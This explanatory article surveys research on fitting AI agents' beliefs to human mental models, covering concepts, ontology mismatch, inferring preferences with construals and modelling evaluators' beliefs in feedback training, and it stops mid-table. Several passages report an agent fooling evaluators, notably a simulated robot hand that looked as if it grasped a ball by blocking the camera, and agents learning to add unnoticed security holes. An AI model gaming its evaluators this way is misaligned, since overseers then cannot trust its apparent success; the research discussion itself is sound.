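# Aligning an AI agent's beliefs with human mental models

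## What it means for an agent's beliefs to fit a human mental model

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a delivery robot and a language model that books meetings through someone's email account. To choose well, an agent needs an internal picture of its surroundings and of what its actions will do. The people around it have their own pictures of the surroundings and of the agent. Aligning an agent's beliefs with human mental models means making these pictures fit well enough that people can predict the agent, understand what it believes and judge whether to accept those beliefs. The work draws on psychology, human-computer interaction, machine learning and automated planning, which sometimes use different words for the same things.

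### Mental models

A mental model is a person's simplified picture of how something works, which they use to predict and explain its behavior. For example, someone who sets a thermostat to 30 degrees so that a cold room will reach 20 sooner thinks of the thermostat as a tap, where turning it further gives more heat. Most household thermostats work more like a switch. They run the heating until the room reaches the chosen temperature, so the higher setting overheats the room without warming it any faster.

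The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than events unfold to anticipate what will happen. Craik required only that a model give the right outputs for its inputs. His example, as Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) recount in *Reasoning about possibilities*, was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that forecast the tides without resembling the earth, the moon or the sea. Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* appeared in 1983, also required a mental model to be iconic, meaning that its structure corresponds as far as possible to that of the situation. The introductory page *What are mental models?* compares it to a stick figure, which keeps the layout of a body but leaves out the fingers.

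Simplification leads to predictable mistakes. Suppose that only one of two statements is true. The first is that Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching TV, and the second is that Mark is at the window and looking out at the garden. When told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, most people in the experiment that Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe concluded that she must be watching TV. This doesn't follow, because the statement about Mark may be the true one, and Jane may then be kneeling without watching TV. People picture each possibility as it would be if true and leave out the ways it could be false. An agent that matched human mental models perfectly would make this error too.

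Researchers in human-computer interaction adopted the term "mental model" in the 1980s and soon used it for several things. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (Carroll and Olson, 1987) distinguishes the user's model of the software, the engineer's model of the design, and the researcher's model of the user. It reserves the term for the user's understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why. The key feature of such a model is that the user can "run" it, trying out an action mentally before typing anything. Users can't do this with rote knowledge. For example, many users of the Michigan Terminal System, a university computer system, printed files by typing two nearly meaningless lines from memory. They knew what the printer would produce, but this didn't help them with new tasks.

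Today's agents make the idea harder to apply because they are opaque, adapt as they go, and act across files and websites on a person's behalf. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the call for a workshop on *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a user who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, the list of files for version-control software to skip. The agent may well read them, and the user may unwittingly send sensitive data to an outside company. They also point out that researchers elicit mental models through interviews, drawings or prediction tests, and that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. A finding that an agent "matches users' mental models" therefore depends partly on which method the researchers used.

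### World models, concepts and ontologies

Most current agents run on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering command. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs score well. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. When an agent learns by trial and error, the score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happened. For example, a reward function might give ten points for a delivery and subtract one for each minute it took.

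An agent's world model is its internal picture of its environment, which it uses to make predictions and choices. A car's navigation system, for example, uses a map with typical speeds to compare routes before the car moves. Engineers wrote that map, and anyone can read it. A neural network usually has to form its world model in training, and the resulting activations are harder to read. Some designs instead put the predictions into words. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, in which a language model writes down the probable result of each possible click on a web page before the agent clicks. People can inspect and correct these predictions, but their accuracy falls sharply the more steps ahead the agent imagines.

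Much of what an agent needs to know is out of its sight. A latent variable is a quantity that the agent cannot observe directly and must infer from what it can observe. Imagine a delivery robot in a hospital that cannot see round the corner into the east corridor. Whether a crowd is standing there is a latent variable. Say the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that there is a crowd, and then its microphone picks up voices, which happens 90% of the time when there is a crowd and 10% of the time when there is none. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

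P(crowd, given voices) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

A Bayesian update is this kind of revision, from a probability before the evidence to a probability after it. Calling the 0.69 a belief means only that the robot's choice of route depends on it, whether or not the robot has experiences.

"Crowd" is a concept, which *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant information. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use the concept to identify birds and can teach it to others.

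An ontology is the set of things, properties and variables a model uses to describe the world. A cook describes a kitchen in terms of ingredients, pans and dishes, while an electrician describes it in terms of circuits, loads and fuses. Neither description is wrong, but the electrician's has no terms for saying that the sauce is about to burn. AI alignment researchers call it an ontology mismatch when an agent and a person describe the same world with different variables.

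### Three senses of fit

People who ask whether an agent's beliefs fit their own mental model may want to know whether they can predict what it will do, whether they can state its beliefs in concepts they already have, or whether they would accept those beliefs after considering them. These mostly go together in a human colleague but need not in a machine. Three invented hospitals, each with a robot that avoids its east corridor, illustrate the differences.

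At the first hospital, the robot stays out of the corridor every afternoon from two to three. The nurses can predict this and plan around it, but they can't explain it. The cause is an internal quantity that combines floor glare, wireless signal strength and time since the last charge, which the robot learned in the building where its makers trained it. No human concept corresponds to this quantity, and an engineer who traced it would find no good reason to avoid the corridor.

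The robot at the next hospital avoids the corridor because it believes the floor is wet, a belief that anyone can put into words. But the floor is dry, and anyone who checks will reject the belief. A faulty moisture sensor switches its reading on and off at random, so nobody can predict which deliveries will take the longer route.

The last robot has picked up a pattern in lift waits, door openings and shift changes that tends to come twenty minutes before the corridor jams. The staff have no concept for this pattern, and the robot's detours surprise them. A building manager who studied the logs for some weeks would learn to see the pattern, check it against the jams that followed and agree that the robot had been right. The manager could then also state the belief and predict the detours. Until then, the belief fits human mental models only in the sense that people would accept it if they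 considered it properly.

The words "after considering them" matter because people can accept a belief without examining it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a fluent explanation can increase acceptance without identifying the real basis of a recommendation, and it says that designing for trust should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. If the second robot announced a wet floor in a pleasant voice and the nurses nodded without looking, their acceptance would mean very little. Even careful acceptance doesn't make a belief true, since people can think something over and still get it wrong, as many do with Jane and the TV.

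### What people represent and what machines represent

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a diagram of the gap between human and machine representations that several later papers reproduce. It has two overlapping circles, H for what humans represent and M for what a machine represents. They form three regions, for what both represent (M∩H), what only humans represent (H−M), and what only the machine represents (M−H). AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports a talk in which Kim placed in M−H the famous move 37 from one of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 games against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game.

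Such gaps also exist between people. In her later talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim gave the example of the Korean word *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that only grows over time. To explain it to an outsider, she would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture, and the outsider would learn new concepts in the process. She expects a wider gap between people and machines, because the two do not share even basics like having families or wanting to survive.

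Kim blames a series of research failures on pretending that M and H are the same. For years, researchers explained image classifiers by scoring the importance of each pixel, largely because people can see pixels. In 2018, she and her colleagues replaced the learned numbers in a trained network with random ones. This made the network's predictions meaningless, but the maps of important pixels looked virtually the same as before. Her team later proved that, for a class of these methods, a score of zero does not show that the network ignores the pixel. These results are good evidence against the methods but weaker evidence about concepts, because a method can fail for reasons unrelated to what the network represents.

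Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that concepts humans and AI systems seem to share would turn out to differ on close inspection. One example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text's tone was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it its own label, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

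Some researchers expect the gap to close by itself as models grow, because the overlap has already increased so quickly. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap will widen as machines surpass human ability, since by definition people do not know how to do what they cannot do. But greater ability does not necessarily come from new concepts. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman skill: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A machine that wins on computing power alone may have no concept that its opponents lack. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case whether M−H, the knowledge that machines have and people don't, contains anything people could learn, as Schut and colleagues tried to do with the chess program AlphaZero and four grandmasters.

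### What to do about the gap

When the robot's detours come from a pattern the staff have no concept for, its makers could respond in four ways. They could retrain it to reason with variables such as "crowded", "wet" and "closed", which would make its reasoning easier to follow but might make it worse at predicting jams. They could leave its concepts alone and make it take the route the nurses expect. The nurses' predictions would then be correct, but the beliefs behind the route would be no easier to understand. They could translate the robot's beliefs into the nearest statement in human terms, which works better the closer that statement is to what the robot believes. Or they could teach the staff the missing concept.

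Kim argues for expanding H by teaching people. At her 2023 talk, an audience member asked why researchers should not shrink M instead. Kim took this as a question about learning all of M, and answered that M is too big, that time is short and that parts of M may be impossible for human intelligence to understand. These are reasons to choose carefully what to learn, but they do not rebut the case for restricting the machine. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that language models do some of the teaching. An LLM would keep track of what a user knows and finds confusing, and use this in conversation to improve the user's mental model of the LLM. Kim and her colleagues concede that this suits cooperative models, and that other methods may be better where the stakes are high and a model might deceive.

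The right choice depends on which kind of fit someone needs. A nurse pushing a bed needs to know which way the robot will turn, while a safety inspector needs to know what the robot believes. Predictable behavior is of little use to the inspector if no one can explain the reasons for it.

### Concepts before values

Most discussion of AI alignment is about how to make AI systems act on human values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must first share the concepts they use to understand the world. If two parties have different concepts, they can agree on the wording of a value but disagree about what it covers. For example, a self-driving car's rule against hitting pedestrians protects only the people its software recognizes as pedestrians. Rane and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber that killed a person crossing the road away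 from a crosswalk, which they attribute to the system having no concept of people crossing outside crosswalks. They also cite an image classifier that had learned to associate the word "wolf" with snow in the background.

Even people can have very different mental models. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton both speak of "motion", but the Aristotelian means changes of quality and the Newtonian means the mechanics of projectiles, so neither can assess the other's claims by their own standards. A young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believes that the tall glass has more juice. The child and the adult may struggle to agree on a fair share, although both want fairness.

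A person and an AI agent can use the same word and mean different things by it. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does is compatible with all three. People still understand each other, even when one thinks of a sweet red apple and another of a sharp green one, because they have similar bodies, senses and upbringings. A machine lacks most of this common ground, so Rane and colleagues want a higher standard of proof for machines than for people. They doubt that the common practice of training a model on people's rankings of its behaviour meets that standard, because nobody knows what such training does to the model's concepts.

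Rane and colleagues argue more convincingly that concepts matter than that they must come first. They observe that humans share most concepts yet disagree violently about values, so shared concepts are not enough for agreement on values. They may not always be necessary either. An adult and a child can settle the quarrel over juice with two identical glasses, even if the child doesn't grasp volume, because they only need to agree on the case in front of them. A narrower claim is easier to defend, which is that when a value depends on a particular concept, such as "pedestrian", someone should check what the machine has in place of that concept before trusting it with the value.

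### Whether a network has an ontology at all

All of this assumes that the machine has an ontology to align, which the forum post *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* questions. The post defines an ontology as the functions, relations and objects in a mind's internal formal language. It traces the idea to a two-stage picture of thinking, in which a mind first describes its input and then reasons about the description. The whole system would then be F(x) = R(O(x)), where O produces the description and R reasons about it. This picture matches how thinking feels from the inside, but that is poor evidence about neural networks. Each layer of a network transforms the output of the layer before, and there may be no point at which describing stops and reasoning starts. Alternatively, it might be possible to split the network after any layer, in which case each split would give a different ontology,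 with no reason to prefer one.

The two-stage picture may be more complicated than necessary. A reader's reply to *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* defines an ontology as an agent's latent variables and their relations to one another and to the sensory data. Another post, *Clarifying alignment fundamentals*, counts every neuron in a network as a concept, whether or not anyone can understand it. Every network then has an ontology, but only because the definition is so broad, and it remains an open question whether any of those concepts match human ones.

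The evidence is mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies in which networks came to encode the state of a game board or the coordinates of places on a map, but also work from 2023 and 2024 in which the models of that time lost track of changing situations and proved fragile when the structure of a problem changed. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesises that ordinary training tends to leave a network's representations fractured, with redundant pieces where one would do, and entangled, so that behaviours that should be independent affect each other. This would explain the mixed evidence, but how far it holds for the largest models is unsettled. If it holds for the hospital robot, the robot may represent "crowded" with one quantity near the lifts and another near the wards, each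 mixed up with something unrelated. The question of whether its concept of a crowd matches the nurses' would then have no single answer. Researchers who study activations have proposed standards for when it is fair to ascribe a belief to a network.

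## Working out which concepts a person is using

Researchers need to find out which concepts a person uses before they can compare them with an agent's. They can ask the person, or infer the person's mental model from what the person does. But people often can't put what they know into words, and very different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same action.

### Asking people directly

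Sanchez and colleagues sort the direct methods into four groups. In interviews and open-ended questionnaires, the researcher chooses the questions. In think-aloud and teach-back sessions, the participant leads by talking through a task or teaching someone else how the system works. In structured judgment tasks, participants rate their understanding or predict what the system will do. In the fourth group, they make something, such as a drawing of the system or piles of related cards.

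Suppose a researcher wants to know how a nurse pictures the hospital robot that avoids the east corridor. In an interview, she might say in her own words that it "doesn't like crowds", but she may have thought of the explanation only because someone asked. If she thinks aloud while planning a delivery, the researcher hears which ideas she uses at work, except those too habitual to mention. Her drawing of the robot might include a camera but no microphone, a mistake that an interviewer might never have thought to ask about. The drawing would reveal little about when she expects the robot to turn around. If she predicts its route on ten afternoons, her score shows how well her mental model works, but she could get all ten right just by remembering that the robot never enters the east corridor after two o'clock.

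Interviews are good at bringing out metaphors. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people at Microsoft who develop systems in which several AI agents work together. The developers pictured these systems as teams, with members such as assistants and reviewers. They also described errors that spread from one agent to the next. A metaphor like this doesn't show what someone expects in a particular case. A developer who speaks of a "reviewer" may or may not expect it to catch the mistakes a human reviewer would.

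The instructions people write can show assumptions they might not mention in an interview. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how people specify a long project for a human colleague and for an AI system. Participants left colleagues room to make decisions but gave the AI rigid directions. From the specifications and follow-up interviews, the researchers identified four mental models of AI, which concerned its reasoning, agency, knowledge and capacity. Participants said their specifications felt complete, but the researchers noted that they struggled to express tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. A person's sense that they have explained everything is therefore weak evidence that they have.

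Satisfaction can be just as misleading. The first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) formed their mental models from what the agents did, because the systems gave them few clear cues beforehand. Some believed they had to hand over a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, which left these users feeling trapped. Most participants still praised the agents' detail and were charitable even when tasks failed, so a satisfaction survey alone would probably have missed the misunderstanding.

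All of these methods are harder to use with agents that change and converse. If an agent adapts to its user or receives an update, an accurate mental model can be out of date soon after the interview. Prediction tests need a correct answer, and there may not be one if the agent handles the same request differently on different days. An agent can also describe itself, and a user who repeats that description in an interview may not understand it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, notes that users develop a mental model partly by imagining themselves doing the system's work. Users who do this with an agent that talks like a person but works quite differently may form the wrong model.

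Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI. They found that researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is, especially in work on explainable AI and self-driving vehicles. These differences in method make it harder to compare findings from different fields.

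*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI reveal more of their mental models than they consciously report. It cites a study of a cooperative word-guessing game in which people revised their mental models after the AI behaved anomalously. The game's log may show the move at which a player changed strategy, even if the player didn't notice the revision or has forgotten it and so couldn't describe it to an interviewer.

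### Inferring wishes and beliefs together

AI researchers already had a method for working backwards from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a reward function and learns behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. An observer watches someone act and infers the reward function that would make sense of it, usually with Bayes' rule:

P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / P(path)

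R is a possible reward function, and P(R) is how probable the observer thought it was before watching. P(path | R) is the probability that someone with those rewards would take this path. To calculate it, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, assuming the person plans well but makes occasional slips. The inferred rewards help predict the person's behavior in other settings. For example, if an assistant learns at home that someone dislikes spinach, it can use that knowledge in a restaurant.

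The calculation also needs an assumption about how the person thinks the world works, and the standard method assumes that they understand it correctly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the method therefore treats the results of people's mistakes as things they wanted. If a pedestrian waits in a bike lane without realizing what it is, the observer may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. Likewise, if someone doesn't apply for financial aid because they don't know they are eligible, the observer may conclude that they don't want it.

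Their solution uses the idea of a construal, the simplified version of a task that a person has in mind while planning. People have limited attention, so they leave out details, and sometimes they leave out one that matters. Rane and colleagues write T for the true rules of how actions change the world and T̃ for the rules in the person's construal. The observer then infers both unknowns at once:

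P(R, T̃ | path) = P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(path)

This observer judges each step by whether it makes sense under the rules the person may have had in mind.

### A worked example

Rane and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who wants a cup of coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food shop. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can sometimes reach only through a building that looks closed but is unlocked. The visits and numbers that follow are invented.

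On Monday the courtyard gate is open, and Alice goes to the bakery. On Tuesday and Wednesday the gate is locked, and she goes to the fast-food shop. The observer starts with even odds on which shop she prefers and on whether she knows about the unlocked building. When Alice thinks she can reach both shops, she goes to her favorite with probability 0.95. When she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one.

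| Alice prefers | She knows about the building | Probability of her three visits |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0024 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0451 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building uses only the top two rows, so the probability that she prefers fast food is 0.0451 / (0.0451 + 0.0024), or 95%. An observer who considers all four rows adds the two in which she prefers the bakery and divides by the total of all four, which gives 0.9524 / 1.0475, or about 91% for the bakery. This observer is also about 95% sure that she doesn't know about the building. Both observers saw the same three visits and calculated correctly, but they reached opposite conclusions because the first never considered that Alice might not know about the building.

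### How much a wrong construal can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on the damage. They compare two observers who learn a way of acting from the same person, one allowing for the person's construal and the other assuming the true rules. The gap is the difference in the total reward that these two ways of acting would earn in the real task:

gap ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. At 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step. When γ is closer to 1, the distant future counts for more, and a misunderstanding can do harm over more steps. The part of the formula that depends on γ rises from 90 to 9,900 when γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

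|R|max is the largest reward or penalty for any single action, since a mistake costs more when more is at stake. The last factor measures how far the construal departs from reality. For each situation and action, it compares the probabilities of what happens next under the true rules and under the construal, adds up the differences and takes the worst case. It is 0 if the two always agree and 2 if they expect completely different outcomes. At the unlocked door, Alice's mismatch is 2, because she would walk through but expects to stay outside.

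This is an upper limit, not an estimate of the typical loss. For a mismatch as large as Alice's, it is too loose to be useful, although Rane and colleagues describe it as tight. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives a limit of 180, but total rewards can only range from −10 to 10, so no gap can exceed 20. The case for modeling construals therefore depends more on the experiments.

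### Mazes and human observers

Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of observer in three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Three-by-three blocks of blue squares stood in the way, but some of the squares were a lighter blue. A person could pass through these "notches", as with the unlocked building. The researchers simulated four people. Two understood the notches and two did not, and in each pair one preferred pink and the other yellow. Each person took one path through each maze, for twelve paths in total.

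The two methods did about equally well when the simulated person understood the notches. The hard case was a person who preferred pink but thought every block was solid. This person could reach pink in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard method confidently assigned the higher reward to yellow, while the joint method correctly assigned it to pink.

The researchers then showed 100 people replays of the paths and asked, for each simulated person, whether that person had realized they could walk through notches and whether they preferred pink to yellow. In the hard case, 70% correctly answered that the person preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% got the preference right. When the person missed the notches and preferred yellow, only 2% chose pink. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), adds a statistical test showing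 that the difference between this 2% and the 70% in the hard case is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants' judgments correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint method and at 0.76 with those of the standard one. Each correlation rests on only four points, one per simulated person, so the figures are less precise than they look. The success rate in the hard case is stronger evidence, but participants had read in the instructions that notches are hard to see and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who overlooks them. The study therefore shows that people can reason about another person's construal when someone has pointed out the possibility, but not how often they think of it unprompted.

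Rane and colleagues also knew in advance which detail a person might overlook and built it into the method. They acknowledge that real situations have countless such details and that a simple hard-coded list would not be enough.

### What evaluators believe an agent has done

People also reveal their values when they judge an agent, and their judgments depend on what they think they saw. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people evaluate videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand only moved between the ball and the camera, and evaluators approved because it looked as if it had grasped the ball. Their feedback rewarded the wrong behavior even though they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

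In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If researchers know that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, they can conclude that the evaluator values grasping, and then reward actual grasping.

Their theory describes an agent's behavior by its features, such as whether code is simple or contains a security hole. The evaluator likes or dislikes each feature to some degree. A behavior's true worth is the sum, over all features, of how strongly each is present times how much the evaluator likes it. The feedback is the same sum, but uses how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. Lang and Forré first assume that researchers know everything in these sums except how much the evaluator likes each feature, and ask whether the feedback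 is enough to work that out.

Sometimes it is. In one of their examples, a child rates four stories that vary in rule-breaking (r), non-linear storytelling (n), scariness (s) and moral lessons (m). The ratings give four equations:

r + m = −3, n + m = 1, s + m = 0, 3n + 2m = 4

The second and fourth give n = 2 and m = −1. The others then give r = −2 and s = 1, so the child enjoys non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. Four ratings are enough to predict how much the child would enjoy any other story with known features.

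Feedback is ambiguous when different sets of preferences would explain it equally well but would assign different values to some possible behavior. In Lang and Forré's example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code, only one of which contains a security hole, and the evaluator misses it. The scores are compatible with any attitude to security holes, including a liking for them, so an agent trained on the wrong guess could learn to add them. Adding a fifth piece in which the evaluator does spot a hole removes the ambiguity, even if they still miss the first one. Feedback from someone who makes mistakes can therefore still be enough, provided that researchers know what the evaluator believed about each piece and that the evaluator at least sometimes notices each feature that matters.

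In practice, researchers don't know the exact list of features in an evaluator's head. Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know them with "belief model covering". One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true worth and feedback that the other could produce. If a model that covers the evaluator's leaves no ambiguity, researchers can use it to recover the true worth of every behavior without knowing the evaluator's own features. However, a covering model can leave more ambiguity than the evaluator's true model, and never leaves less.

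They demonstrate this with a hand that can press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one, but doesn't care which way up the scene is. A model that treats every position separately covers the evaluator's simpler model. If researchers also require mirror-image positions to have equal rewards, the feedback fully determines the rewards. Without this requirement, the evaluator's feedback would stay the same if researchers added a point for pressing the button in one position and subtracted one for pressing it in the mirror-image position.

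Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model for real tasks by using the activations of a large neural network as the features. The network would also have to represent what the evaluator believes, including any mistaken beliefs. It might do so if researchers withheld whatever the evaluator couldn't see, prompted the network to think like a typical evaluator, or used an earlier, less capable version. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a network can imitate a mistaken person in its answers while still representing the truth internally. Their paper is theoretical, and the method has yet to be tested in practice.

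### What evaluators believe an agent can do

An evaluator can see exactly what an agent did and still misjudge what it is capable of. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of behaviors and training moves the agent towards the ones they prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A person who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car is clumsy, that preference could send it over the edge. A person who underestimates a skillful car will make it take a needless detour.

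Some standard models of human preferences assume that people judge each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that people judge it by how they imagine the agent will act. An action scores well if it would leave the imagined agent better off than that agent's usual choice would. When people compare two behaviors, they are more likely to prefer the one with the higher total score.

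They also prove a limit on the harm. Some belief about the agent would lead people to give the most useful feedback. If a person's estimate of an action's worth differs by at most δ from the estimate they would make with that belief, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in total reward. The limit is 10 when δ is 1 and γ is 0.9. The proof covers a simple setting, in which people compare single steps without error and the agent learns a separate choice for each situation.

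In a simulation on a grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often simulated evaluators thought it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, evaluators who knew this produced an agent with an average score of −7.36. Evaluators who thought it never moved at random produced one that learned to walk too close to the cliffs and averaged −8.45. But accurate beliefs did not always help. When the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, evaluators who thought it never did produced an agent that averaged 3.11, compared with 1.47 for evaluators with the correct belief.

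A study with people tested whether beliefs about ability change preferences. Participants saw a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 participants, the analysis included 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The comparison used only answers given with extreme confidence.

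A crash video might make people more nervous about driving in general without changing their beliefs about this particular car. To check, the researchers asked which skills the car should learn, and the crash group answered more negatively. This suggests that their beliefs about the car changed, though general nervousness may still explain part of their preference for caution. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators how the current agent behaves before asking for their preferences. The recordings have to be representative, because hiding the failures would manipulate the evaluators.

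### When behavior fits several explanations

A common objection to all such methods is that behavior can't reveal both goals and beliefs, because with strange enough beliefs, almost any goal can explain almost any action. Lang and Forré describe an extreme case, a belief model with a single feature called "goodness". If the goodness the evaluator believes is present always equals their feedback, the model fits perfectly. But it is useless for learning what they value, because specifying it requires already knowing the true worth of every behavior.

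The objection applies to Alice's visits if the observer never saw Monday, when the gate was open. After Tuesday and Wednesday, an observer who considers all four explanations is about 65% sure that she prefers fast food. After a hundred such mornings, the observer is almost certain that she doesn't know about the building, but the odds on her preference are back to about even, because someone who sees only one shop goes there whichever food they prefer. In the mazes, people who miss the notches also leave similar paths whichever goal they prefer, except where both goals are openly reachable.

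The observer's starting belief also matters. If the observer begins 99% sure that Alice knows about the building, perhaps because she has lived next door for years, all three visits imply a 79% probability that she prefers fast food. With even starting odds, the probability that she prefers the bakery was 91%.

The objection therefore holds for repeated observations of one situation, but it doesn't rule out the joint method. Monday's visit distinguished between the explanations because it removed the obstacle that Alice might not have known how to get past. The standard method is no safer, because it handles the same uncertainty by assuming that people understand their situation. That assumption led it to give a 95% probability that Alice prefers fast food.

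A harder problem arises when the correct explanation is not among those the observers consider. If Alice believes that the bakery closes early on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, neither observer can discover this, because neither considers it. A short interview might reveal it. Direct methods can suggest which construals to consider, and behavior can then help test whether people act on what they said.

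How much of this an agent needs to resolve depends on its task. To predict where Alice will go on the next morning that the gate is locked, it hardly needs to know why she goes to the fast-food shop. It does need to know why if someone is about to put up a sign on the unlocked building, or if it wants to help her get the coffee she would like best. It could ask whether she knows about the way through, but the question itself would tell her. A researcher measuring her original mental model would have to avoid asking, but an assistant could mention the building and see where she goes.

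## Measuring and narrowing the gap between machine and human concepts

Once researchers know roughly which concepts people use, they can test whether a machine has similar ones. Suppose interviews suggest that nurses sort what the hospital robot meets in a corridor into people, equipment and spills. A researcher can show the nurses and the robot the same pictures and compare which ones each treats as alike. She needs this indirect test because the activations in the robot's neural network have no labels, so she can't look up "people" there. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar and different. The systems don't need a common vocabulary, so the same methods work for people, neural networks and recordings of brain activity.

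### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who sees a dog, a cat and a van and picks the van treats the dog and the cat as the most similar pair. Participants don't have to name a concept or rate similarity with a number, which different people would do in different ways. Much of the research uses the THINGS collection, which has photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and about 4.7 million choices by some 12,000 people.

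To get a neural network's choice, researchers show it each picture separately and record the activations in one of its layers as a list of numbers. They calculate how similar each pair of lists is, and the item outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use a common formula that turns the similarities into probabilities:

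P(van is the odd one out) = e^(S(dog, cat)/T) / (e^(S(dog, cat)/T) + e^(S(dog, van)/T) + e^(S(cat, van)/T))

S is the similarity of a pair, and T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most similar pair. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0 and T is 1, the probability of picking the van is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 0.67. Lowering T to 0.5 raises it to 0.87. Researchers can adjust T until the network's answers vary about as much as people's do.

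The usual score is the share of triplets on which the network and people make the same choice. Guessing would score 33%. A network can't get a perfect score when people disagree, so researchers also measure how often people agree with one another. In one test, 30 people judged the same 1,000 THINGS triplets, and on average a person's choice matched the most common choice of the others 67.8% of the time.

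### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares all the pairs of items at once, whereas the odd-one-out task uses only the most similar pair in each triplet. Researchers make one table of how dissimilar the machine's activations are for each pair, and a second table for people, from ratings or many odd-one-out choices. They then correlate the two tables, usually with the Spearman correlation, which compares only how the pairs rank by dissimilarity, so the tables can use different units. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

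In an invented example, people sort a white dog, a black cat, a white van and a black car mostly by kind, while an agent sorts them mostly by color. In each column, 1 marks the most similar pair.

| Pair | People's rank | Agent's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
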